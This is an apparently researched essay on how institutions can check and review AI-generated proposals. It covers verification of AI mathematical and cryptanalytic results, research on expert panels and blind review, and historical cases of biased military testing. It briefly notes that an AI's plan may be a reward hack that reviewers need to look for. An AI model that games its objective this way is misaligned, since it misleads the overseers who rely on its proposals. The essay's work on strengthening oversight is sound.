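In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out. A program can also check the claim, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz showed in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), using another formal language, Isabelle.

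Neither check explains why the map works. Tao's post rebuilds it from the multiplication of simpler polynomials, but he still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. We can be sure of the result without an explanation because the AI supplied the map itself. An overseer can ask for other proposals in a similar form, such as a complete timetable instead of an argument that a good one exists.

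Checking by hand takes much longer when the answer is an argument. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof's mathematical tools were not new and that several of the experts would have found a proof of the conjecture far richer. Those are judgements about the value of the result, which checking its correctness does not provide.

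A proof checker also cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had found solutions already in print, according to Live in the Future (2026). But for an institution choosing a plan, a rediscovered one may be better than a new one, because someone may have already tried it.

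### Claims that a short trial can measure

Claims are much easier to check when they can be tested directly, as some can in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described several attacks found by the company's Mythos Preview model. One recovers the secret key from a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. Researchers can test this attack by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack finds it.

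Researchers could not run such a trial for an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because the attack would need an impossible amount of data. They had to study the reasoning instead. The model discovered the attack in a week, but two researchers who were not experts in cryptography took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

A trial covers only the conditions in which somebody ran it. Another of the attacks was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It cut the expected work for the smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. For the two larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) reports that estimates fell from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$. Both attacks would still take far too many steps for anyone to run, so the figures rest on calculation.

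A hospital would face the same limit if it tried an extra nurse for a month in spring and then had to predict the effect in winter. It would also have to choose what to measure, since recording waits from registration could make holding patients in ambulances look like a success. Unlike running an attack on a test key, a live trial also puts people at risk.

### When a verified result does not settle what to do

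The remaining plans are hard to check for different reasons. If a plan takes ten years to show results, waiting for them means not deciding. If a plan runs only once, a good outcome may have been luck. If an opponent adapts, earlier tests may no longer apply, and a simulation helps only as far as the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

Choosing an encryption standard has all these difficulties. Attackers can store data now and decrypt it many years later, replacing a standard is slow, and attacks keep improving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised two methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, meant to resist future quantum computers. Both rely on the difficulty of finding hidden points in lattices, which are regular grids in hundreds of dimensions. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM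 already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with Lean proofs, that an internal Claude model had produced. One describes a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that NIST's standards use. The attack exploits the extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption with these lattices faster. The other three support the security of lattice systems. Martin notes that, by Anthropic's account, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

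Even with that comparison done, a bank could not tell from the theorem whether to change its encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, explains why in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Several of its members received the results two weeks before publication. If $n$ is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts is fixed, the attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, a number that grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the NIST standards keep $n$ at 256 and add parts to increase security. At these sizes, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already hopeless. The panel calls its scale "galactic" because even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short.

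CIRG therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because delay would leave them on older systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily. It also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, so it recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace. It urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

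NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. The lattice papers may not be the only reason for that urgency, because US agencies had warned the day before that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) recommended that organisations already using the new standards do nothing for the moment, since a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was the greater danger. Anthropic had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before (Newsroom America, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected*).

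These judgements depend on how quickly attacks will improve, when large quantum computers will arrive, and what can go wrong in a hasty change. None of these can be derived from the theorem, so experts who accept its proof can still disagree about all of them.

HAWK's designers reached a decision much faster. They withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published its attack on 28 July 2026. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* puts the gap at 17 hours. The designers could act quickly because they had known about the attack since June and had spent weeks checking it privately. It also helped that the attack could be run from start to finish.

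HAWK was withdrawn even though its larger versions were still impractical to break and the attack on them still took exponential time. Restoring the original level of security would have meant doubling the keys, which removed much of the reason to choose HAWK over its rivals. Nobody was using it yet, so withdrawing it disrupted no one. ML-KEM was in use across the internet and had lost no practical security. An institution with a fixed rule to withdraw any scheme with a proven new weakness would have made the mistake of withdrawing ML-KEM as well.

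### Whether strategy can be made verifiable

If more of an organisation's strategy could be tested like a cipher or a proof, fewer decisions would depend on judgement. Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Can AI Do Strategy?* about whether this is possible. Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable enough for a machine to learn. He proposes three kinds of measurement. In the first, AI systems would forecast events such as product launches or how share prices react to a company's announcement. In the second, experts would compare AI plans with human ones. The third would test abilities that matter in a chief executive, such as reasoning about cause and effect.

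An overseer would learn more from these measurements about the system than about the plan under review. Good forecasts of a hundred product launches are a reason to take the next forecast seriously, provided the next launch resembles the others. Expert comparisons depend on how promising a plan looks to the experts, and that kind of judgement failed on AlphaGo's move 37. Investors made the same kind of judgement in a study Csaszar cites, in which they were experienced and rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. Share prices move quickly enough to measure, but a system trained to raise them could learn to do so without making the company stronger.

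Teppo Felin, another contributor, argues that AI cannot do strategy at all, because it recombines patterns from the past while strategy needs causal theories about the future. In Felin's example, a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. On this view, an AI could fluently repeat established opinion but could not produce or evaluate a new theory.

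Such a broad claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, since the Jacobian counterexample and the 3-SAT algorithm were not in the existing literature. These results are weaker evidence against Felin's point about strategy, because a company cannot try a thousand mergers the way an AI can try many odd mathematical ideas and discard the ones that fail a check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an overseer should give an AI's record in mathematics little weight when judging its proposal for a merger or a military campaign.

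Csaszar's practical advice is similar. He would use AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak or ambiguous. Better measurement may move some claims out of the second group. For the rest, an institution still has to rely on its reviewers' judgement, which depends on whom it chooses and what it lets them see.

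## Choosing the reviewers and what they are shown

Most of the evidence on how to choose reviewers and what to show them comes from studies of people judging other people's ideas, so it applies to AI proposals only by analogy. Research on how people react to advice from a machine is more directly relevant, but little of it concerns anything as complicated as a strategy.

### Experts and unfamiliar ideas

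The obvious reviewers are experts in the subject. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how experts judge new ideas, using a real competition for research funding at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. About a third of the reviewers had published on these diseases, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to the field. Each reviewer worked alone and scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names.

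Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own work. They measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's papers, and the most distant reviewers gave scores about a point higher than the closest ones. They think experts notice more faults. This makes close experts useful, but it also makes scores hard to compare, because a proposal can lose a point just by being assigned to someone who knows the field.

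Novelty had a separate effect on scores, which rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A proposal counted as novel if many of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Distant reviewers did not favor novelty more than close ones did. An institution that replaces its specialists with outsiders can therefore expect higher scores for all proposals, which is like lowering the pass mark, but the most novel proposals will still be at a disadvantage.

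Nobody knows which of the 150 proposals were good, though. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the very novel ones were worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

Lee (2016) describes a study in which Stanford professor Justin Berg and his team collected more than 150 videos of new circus acts and had 339 circus professionals watch ten each. The professionals predicted how much audiences would like, share and pay to support each act, and the team compared these predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators overrated their own acts but judged other creators' acts better than managers did. Managers undervalued the unconventional acts, which included some of the biggest successes as well as some failures. According to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016),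 the managers did no better than ordinary observers with no circus background.

Most of these managers had once created acts. Managers who still created acts also forecast better than those who only managed. To test whether the role itself made the difference, Berg ran a laboratory experiment that assigned roles at random. Some participants invented new products, while others listed criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, and the inventors more often ranked the consumers' favorite first.

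But that idea was also highly novel, so inventing things may only have made people more favourable to novelty. An institution needs reviewers who can tell good strange plans from bad ones, and a test with only one strange idea, a good one, cannot measure this. Circus acts are also an easy case in one respect, since an act succeeds by being popular, whereas a hospital's staff may like a plan that does nothing for its patients.

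The two studies suggest using different people for different jobs. Specialists close to the subject are the best people to look for faults. To forecast whether the plan will succeed, the institution should include people who regularly draw up such plans but had no part in this one. Seniority is a poor substitute for that experience. Berg, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, concludes that people's forecasts of new ideas probably don't improve as they learn more about their field, and may get worse.

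### How many reviewers, and how much they have to read

Expert reviewers disagree so much that a single opinion is worth little. In the medical school's competition, differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of the variation in scores, or about a fifth after allowing for chance. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from their particular reactions to particular proposals. If $\rho$ is the share that reflects the proposal when one person scores it, the share for the average of $k$ independent reviewers is

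$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.2, this comes to 20 per cent for one reviewer, 56 per cent for five and 79 per cent for fifteen. The gain from one to five is larger than the gain from five to fifteen. But the formula only measures how well an average captures what reviewers agree on, and they may agree on a mistake. If all fifteen distrust anything unusual, averaging their judgements will not remove that bias.

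Companies tend to have a few busy managers meet to work through a pile of applications, and rarely ask fifteen people to score a proposal in private. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examines 556 applications for research money that employees of a large engineering firm submitted between 2006 and 2008. The firm's eight panels funded 43 per cent of them in full and 22 per cent not at all. The study counted a proposal as novel if it combined areas of expertise that no employee's profile had combined before. Proposals of middling novelty received the largest share of what they asked for.

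Novel projects did worse when the panel had more to read. The average meeting covered 44 proposals, and one covered 118. In the one panel for which the researchers had the running order, novel projects also got less support later in the meeting. Panels with a wider mix of expertise were more willing to fund novel projects, which Criscuolo and colleagues attribute to a better chance that someone on the panel understands the unfamiliar part. Criscuolo recommends bringing in experts from outside the firm with no relationship to the applicants.

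The researchers did not assign panels at random and could not observe how the projects turned out. A varied panel that funds more novel projects may be rejecting fewer good projects, accepting more bad ones, or both. The finding on workload is easier to act on, because hardly anyone would defend rejecting a plan for coming up at the end of a long meeting.

These panels also made their decisions in front of colleagues. One member, describing proposals outside the member's own specialism, admitted to being "very influenced by who's commented on it". If reviewers hear each other's views first, five opinions can carry little more information than one, so averaging them adds little. Scoring alone before any discussion avoids this, but it does not remove the penalty for novelty, since the medical reviewers scored alone and still applied it. Neither study compared private scoring with open discussion,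 so the case for private scoring rests mainly on the arithmetic of averaging.

There is some direct evidence that AI can make reviewers' opinions more alike. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent experiments, describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals' judgements more accurate but less varied. The reduced variety weakened the group's combined judgement unless the advice differed from person to person. A panel that reads the AI's own case for its plan before scoring runs the same risk, even if the quality of the writing doesn't unfairly sway reviewers.

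### What changes when reviewers know a machine made the plan

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes (algorithm aversion), while Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's (algorithm appreciation). These two well-known studies seem to contradict each other, but Irlenbusch argues that neither aversion nor appreciation is a fixed attitude and that people rely on machines selectively.

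*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans and when they don't. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the task called for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example that people favour AI for sales forecasts but resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, although it does at least as well as people, because they want a doctor to treat them as individuals.

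People can react differently to the same system. A recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work, while the applicants find it very personal. By the same logic, hospital managers who think their department is unlike any other may well distrust a plan that impresses an outside consultant.

Averages across all studies are less helpful. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found a slight aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, but they think it varies with the wording and setting and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. An average can also hide strong feelings. In one auction experiment in Irlenbusch's survey, buyers on average offered about the same for art by humans and by AI. Once they knew the origin, those who liked technology paid extra for the AI's work, and those hostile to AI showed a stronger preference for human work. A panel may have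 only five members, so its verdict could depend on which of these people it happens to include.

Aversion is stronger when people have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated human and AI content about equally when they only had to evaluate it, but preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it. A panel might therefore score an AI's plan fairly, but the executive who has to carry it out might still refuse. Responsibility also seems to matter. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences of following it. That can be a sensible reaction from someone who will take the blame for a system they do not control, and changing what the reviewers see will not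 fix it.

Hiding the source is the simplest way to keep these reactions out of the scores. In another experiment from the survey, listeners valued AI-made music as much as human-made music until they learned its source. Their appreciation and the price they would pay then fell sharply. Blind review also guards against deference like that shown by AlphaGo's commentators in game 4.

But the source is sometimes relevant. A plan from an AI may be a reward hack, and reviewers who know its source can look for one. They may also want to know how well the system has done on similar problems. So it makes sense to collect blind scores first, then reveal the source and the system's record. In forecasting experiments that Irlenbusch reviews, people became less averse to an algorithm when they saw how its performance compared with their own. Explaining how a system worked helped less reliably, and sometimes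 lowered trust because the system's logic looked odd.

### Making a blind comparison

A proposal's layout or style can reveal whether a human or an AI wrote it, even without a label. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) dealt with this by having a language model put every research idea under the same headings, such as problem, solution and key insight. Each survey contained six AI ideas and one human idea, in random order. The same human idea appeared in every round, so a change in its score would reveal a change in the reviewers' standards. An institution could reuse one of its old plans in this way. It would need to include some human plans anyway, because reviewers are not blind if they know that every proposal comes from an AI.

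A common format can also make weak points easier to compare. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) collected scores for AI-written and human-written plans for eight research projects. Unlike the AI reviewers, the human reviewers showed no bias towards the AI plans. They scored those plans 3.24 on the criterion covering feasibility, timeline and awareness of risk, and 3.46 to 3.77 on the other three criteria. The AI plans tended to be too ambitious, with unrealistic or suspiciously round timelines. An overall score could hide this weakness, so reviewers should rate feasibility separately.

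The closest thing to a blind test of AI-generated tactics comes from football. *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Google DeepMind developed with Liverpool FC for corner kicks, in which the attacking team restarts play from a corner of the pitch. The researchers trained and tested it on 7,176 Premier League corners. Given the positions and movements of all 22 players, it suggests adjustments to one team's players that should make a shot at goal more or less likely.

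Five of the club's experts took part: three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant. For each of 50 corners, they saw two diagrams side by side, one showing the real set-up and the other showing the defenders as adjusted by TacticAI. The researchers left out team and player names, and swapped the two diagrams for a random subset of corners so that position would not reveal which was which. The experts judged whether the change made the defence better (+1), worse (−1) or neither (0). TacticAI's suggestions scored 0.7 on average, and a majority of the experts favoured them for 45 of the 50 corners.

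In a separate task, the experts had to say whether single diagrams were real or generated. They scored 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while a computer classifier that was only guessing scored 0.53. Most of them looked for something very unusual, such as an opponent left in clear space. They rarely found it because the designers had trained TacticAI to reproduce real set-ups and wanted its changes to be subtle. A move like AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line would have stood out. Blind review therefore works best for proposals that resemble ordinary practice. Reviewers may guess that a machine produced a strange strategy, and even if they don't, they can still mark it down for being strange.

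### Why the experts' approval is not proof

Wang and colleagues, who published *TacticAI* in 2024, did not report trying the system's suggestions in a match. The diagrams also left the attackers in place, but real attackers would respond to a different defence. The system's own predictor estimated that the changes cut the chance of a shot from 75 to 69 per cent, on corners that had produced one. But the predictor was trained on the same collection of corners as the part that made the suggestions, so both could make the same errors.

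The experts' agreement with each other is weak evidence for a similar reason. They learned what good defending looks like from the same sport, so a tactic that fits their shared idea of it will please all of them whether or not it prevents goals. Their approval is a good reason to think the suggestions are sensible and worth trying. A suggestion they disliked could still be worth trying too, since professionals at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake.

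The researchers had good reason to ask experts instead of waiting for results. About 24 per cent of the corners in their data led to a shot. If the new set-ups reduced this to 20 per cent, a club would need about 1,700 corners with the suggestions and 1,700 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. A team defends roughly five corners a match, so the trial would take about 18 league seasons.

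Sometimes people can carry out ideas before judging them. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out 43 research ideas, some from AI and some from humans, and reviewers scored the finished projects. Across all 181 reviews, the human ideas scored significantly higher on soundness, effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. When the researchers averaged the reviews of each project, so that every idea counted once, none of the differences was significant. Averaging is safer because four reviews of one project mostly provide information about that project, not about AI or human ideas in general. Similarly, an institution with five enthusiastic reviews of an AI's plan has evidence about only that plan, and it won't have evidence of the plan's effects until someone carries it out.

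### A review procedure

An institution could combine these findings in the following procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole. Steps marked "Analogy" are supported only by studies of human ideas.

| Step | Finding behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at least five people. Include specialists close to the subject and people who draw up similar plans but had no part in this one. | Close experts are more critical, as Boudreau and colleagues found. Creators forecast other people's ideas better than managers, as Lee reports. | Analogy |
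| Mix their fields, give them few plans per sitting, and start with the least familiar. | Criscuolo and colleagues found more support for novelty on varied panels and less under heavy workloads. | Analogy |
| Put all plans in one format, hide their source, and include human plans, one of which the panel has scored before. | Listeners valued the same music less once they knew AI had made it. Wang and colleagues showed that a blind comparison of tactics is practical. | Direct, but not for very strange plans |
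| Have reviewers score alone, before any discussion and before reading the AI's own case. | AI advice made people's judgements more alike, according to Irlenbusch. | Direct for the AI's case, analogy for discussion |
| Score feasibility separately from expected benefit. | Feasibility was the weakest part of AI-written physics plans. | Direct |
| Reveal the source and the system's record, let reviewers change their scores, and keep both sets. | Feedback on performance reduced aversion to algorithms. | Direct, but from simpler tasks |
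| Adjust for reviewers who are harsh on everything. | Scores depended on how close the reviewer was to the subject. | Analogy |

The panel also needs a rule for plans that score badly because they are strange. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a measure of how novel each proposal is and warning them about their own limits. An institution could go further and require anyone who rejects a plan to name a specific fault that someone can check, such as a step that needs more nurses than the hospital employs. If reviewers dislike a very unusual plan but can't find a fault in it, the panel should record that and consider testing the plan, provided the test would do little harm.

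## Keeping a test independent of those with a stake in it

A test can settle a question that divides reviewers only if it is fair, and the people who run it may have something to lose from the result. Armed forces have long had this problem. They have to choose their doctrine, the principles and methods by which they expect to fight, years before they find out in war whether they chose well. The officers who judge a new method have usually made their careers with the old one. Because people invented these methods, their history is only indirect evidence about proposals from an AI.

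### A gun tested on solid ground

A naval gunner has to aim from a rolling ship. Until the late 1890s, gunners set the barrel at the right angle for the range and waited for the roll to bring the target into their sights. They had to fire slightly early to allow for the delay between deciding to fire and pressing the button, and each gunner learned the length of that delay through long practice. The historian Morison (1950) describes how this changed, in an essay now best known as *Gunfire at Sea*.

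In 1898, the British captain Percy Scott noticed during target practice in rough weather that one gunner was more accurate than the rest. The man was unconsciously moving the barrel up and down to cancel part of the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears on his ship's guns so that every gunner could do this easily. He also remounted the telescopic sights, which used to hit gunners in the eye when the gun recoiled, and set up a small moving target for daily practice. His gunners could then keep their guns on the target throughout the roll, a method called continuous-aim fire.

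William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports that gave the scores from both navies' ships, described the equipment and training, and explained what was wrong with the American gear.

Morison puts the overall improvement in gunnery accuracy at about 3,000 per cent. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and scored two hits between them, both on its sails. Six years later, at the same range, one gunner made 15 hits in a minute on a target measuring 75 by 25 feet. The two shoots are not a controlled comparison, since the targets differed and the later score came from a single gunner, but luck could hardly explain so large a change.

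The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, at first filed the reports without answering them. Sims then sent copies to other officers, and the Bureau had to respond. It replied that American equipment was as good as British equipment, that any fault lay in the gunners' training, and that continuous-aim fire was impossible. In its experiments, five men working the gear of a six-inch gun could not move the barrel fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

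The Bureau had run these experiments on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to set a heavy barrel moving and then stop it. On a rolling ship, the barrel's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship moves around it, so the gunner has much less work to do. The Bureau may have measured accurately, but it tested a different task from aiming at sea. Gunners on Scott's ships and some American ones were already doing what the Bureau had declared impossible.

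The men in the Bureau had also designed the gear that Sims was criticising. Morison thinks they honestly disbelieved his claims but were also protecting their own devices and the kind of navy they knew. They could point to the war with Spain, which the old gunnery had just won, although only 121 of 9,500 shots had hit. Bias of this sort can affect a test even if nobody fakes a result. When the experiment gave the answer the Bureau expected, nobody there had much reason to look for a flaw. A tester who hoped the method would work would probably have asked at once whether testing on solid ground made a difference.

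Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years. The evidence had been in the Bureau's files all along, but the decision changed when the matter reached someone who had authority over the Bureau and had not helped design its guns.

Bradley Fiske, another officer, was less fortunate. In 1892 he put a telescopic sight on an American ship and sketched a rough version of continuous aim, but his commanding officer judged the sight useless. Fiske turned to other inventions, and the idea made no progress until Scott came upon it independently.

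Morison was Sims's son-in-law, and his account favours Sims. Sims was wrong on some other technical matters, so the Bureau was right to want a test before adopting his method, but the test needed to be done at sea.

### Pressure from outside or careers inside

Political scientists disagree about whether armed forces usually need outside pressure, such as Roosevelt's, to make major changes. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argues that they tend to resist such changes until they are defeated, or until civilian leaders who fear defeat intervene with the help of officers who have unconventional ideas. One of his main examples is the air defence system that Britain built before the Second World War. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that change comes slowly and from within, as senior officers form a new theory of how to win and open promotion paths for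 younger officers who master it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) lists carrier aviation and the US Marines' amphibious landings among Rosen's cases.

If Posen is right, a review should let outsiders overrule the institution's own experts, but if Rosen is right, an order from outside will achieve little unless people who understand the new method can expect a career in the organisation. The gunnery case partly fits both views. A civilian president intervened, but he gave the work to a naval officer, and Morison notes that gunnery officers soon became some of the most important people on a ship and were promoted accordingly.

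Adam Grissom pointed out in a 2006 review of research on military innovation that the leading explanations all start at the top of the hierarchy, while some changes begin with the people who do the fighting. Continuous-aim fire, for example, began with a gunner whom Morison does not name.

### Carriers, games and exercises

After the First World War, nobody knew whether aircraft at sea would only scout for battleships or could sink a fleet alone. The US Navy converted a coal ship into its first carrier, *Langley*, which its history site calls an experimental platform. The Navy studied the question in two ways for nearly two decades.

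One was the war game, in which officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, moved model fleets according to written rules. Sims became the college's president, and *Carrier Evolution V* recounts that by 1921 the games had convinced him that battleships had little future. By March 1922, after watching bombing tests off Virginia, he had written that the battleship was dead. Those tests had a flaw much like the Bureau's, but theirs favoured the new weapon. In the best known of them, aircraft sank a captured German battleship lying at anchor with no crew to fire back or repair damage. The army airmen who dropped the bombs were campaigning for an independent air force.

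Games could include ships and aircraft that nobody had built yet. StrategyPage notes that when the slow *Langley* was the only American carrier, two much larger ones, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were already under construction, and that aircraft were changing too fast for exercises to keep up. Players could simulate air strikes on a fleet at sea before real aircraft could carry them out. But a game's accuracy depended on its rules, and somebody had to guess how fast a carrier could launch its aircraft and how many bombs would hit.

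The other method was a series of large exercises with real ships, called Fleet Problems. The first four had no real carrier. *Langley* joined the fifth in March 1925, according to MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*. Later that year Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the War College, took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons. In the games, a carrier's power had depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air together, so on *Langley* he packed more aircraft onto the deck and sped up launches and landings. Some longer-serving aviators thought this was dangerous, and Reeves had only recently qualified, as an observer rather than a pilot. But he showed that crews could do it, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* says his changes became the basis for all American carrier operations.

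The carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* joined the exercises in January 1929, in Fleet Problem IX. *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a successful surprise attack on the Panama Canal, but the umpires ruled that the enemy sank it later that day. Enthusiasts and sceptics could each have cited part of this result, but they didn't have to settle the argument then because another exercise followed the next year. In that exercise, according to Naval Aviation News, one side had *Saratoga* and *Langley* and the other had *Lexington*. Aircraft from *Lexington* surprised the other two carriers and put both out of action. One exercise alone would have been a poor guide, but together the two suggested that a carrier could strike a crippling blow and was just as easy to cripple, so a great deal depended on finding the enemy first.

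People still argue over which method deserves the credit. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, says the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution. A dive-bomber pilot writing on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog insists that the fleet, not the college, developed carrier tactics. The pilot is also mystified that the navy was so unprepared for the attack on Pearl Harbor after years of such exercises, a reminder that an institution can run a good test and still not act on the results.

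The carriers are one of Rosen's strongest cases, since the navy did most of the work itself and flying became a route to high rank. But civilians also contributed. The 1922 Washington naval treaty limited battleships and left the navy with two unfinished battlecruisers, which it converted into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers with flying qualifications.

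### Millennium Challenge 2002

In 2002 the US military ran a much more expensive test that it could run only once. Millennium Challenge cost $250 million, lasted three weeks and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise's main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through better information and closer coordination.

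*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the war game. A blue team of 350 people played the American side, and a red team of 90 played a hostile force in the Persian Gulf, in a scenario set in 2007. General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead the red team. Van Riper openly doubted the new concepts, and Kernan publicly promised that the red team would be able to win.

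Blue opened with an ultimatum that red could not accept, so Van Riper struck first. He had given his orders by courier and signal light, which blue could not intercept. Missiles from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships, along with speedboats full of explosives, overwhelmed the blue fleet's defences. By Zenko's count, red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in at most ten minutes.

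The Spokesman-Review reports that an adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war and refloated all but four of the ships. According to *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), the controllers based the losses on the minimum number of ships that blue needed to carry on. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to red's forces. Red had to expose its air defences so that blue could destroy them, and could not fire on blue's transport aircraft. When blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers had red's troops on two of them surrender. Van Riper gave up command after six days.

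Kernan explained the reasons at a press briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Congress had ordered an experiment with live forces as well as simulated ones, and some of the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If red had used chemical weapons on a landing zone, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere. The forces in the exercise could do neither, so the controllers forbade red to use them.

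Kernan also thought the sinking of the fleet was partly a result of how the simulation was run. The real ships had to stay in fixed training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. The navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

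These serious objections make the 19 sinkings a poor estimate of what such an attack would do to a real fleet. The attack still exposed an intelligence failure that switched-off defences cannot explain. Major General Dean Cash, who directed concept development at the command, said the new intelligence method, operational net assessment, had "obviously" failed, because blue's staff had no idea the strike was coming.

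Refloating the ships was also defensible, since otherwise thousands of troops would have lost their training. It did no harm to the test as long as someone recorded the first result and nobody treated the scripted battles as evidence. But the organisers did not keep the training separate from the test. Van Riper describes a planned raid that blue's commander cited as proof of the new intelligence method. The information behind it had come directly from the controllers, who later reworked the plan to connect it to the method's database. In a passage of its final report that Zenko quotes, the command concedes that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a blue victory.

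Cash told reporters that his own directorate had developed the concepts and that his office had designed the experiment. He also said he worked hard to make a concept fail. He may well have meant it, but the Bureau of Ordnance had been in much the same position. The controllers also had a conflict, because they had to judge the fighting fairly and keep it on schedule. Van Riper was not neutral either. He set out to show that the concepts were dangerous, which made him a good opponent but would have made him a poor judge.

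The experiment did influence later decisions. Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment. This seems inconsistent with Zenko's report that officials told the press every major concept had been validated. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, called the defeat a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 red teams, by his own estimate.

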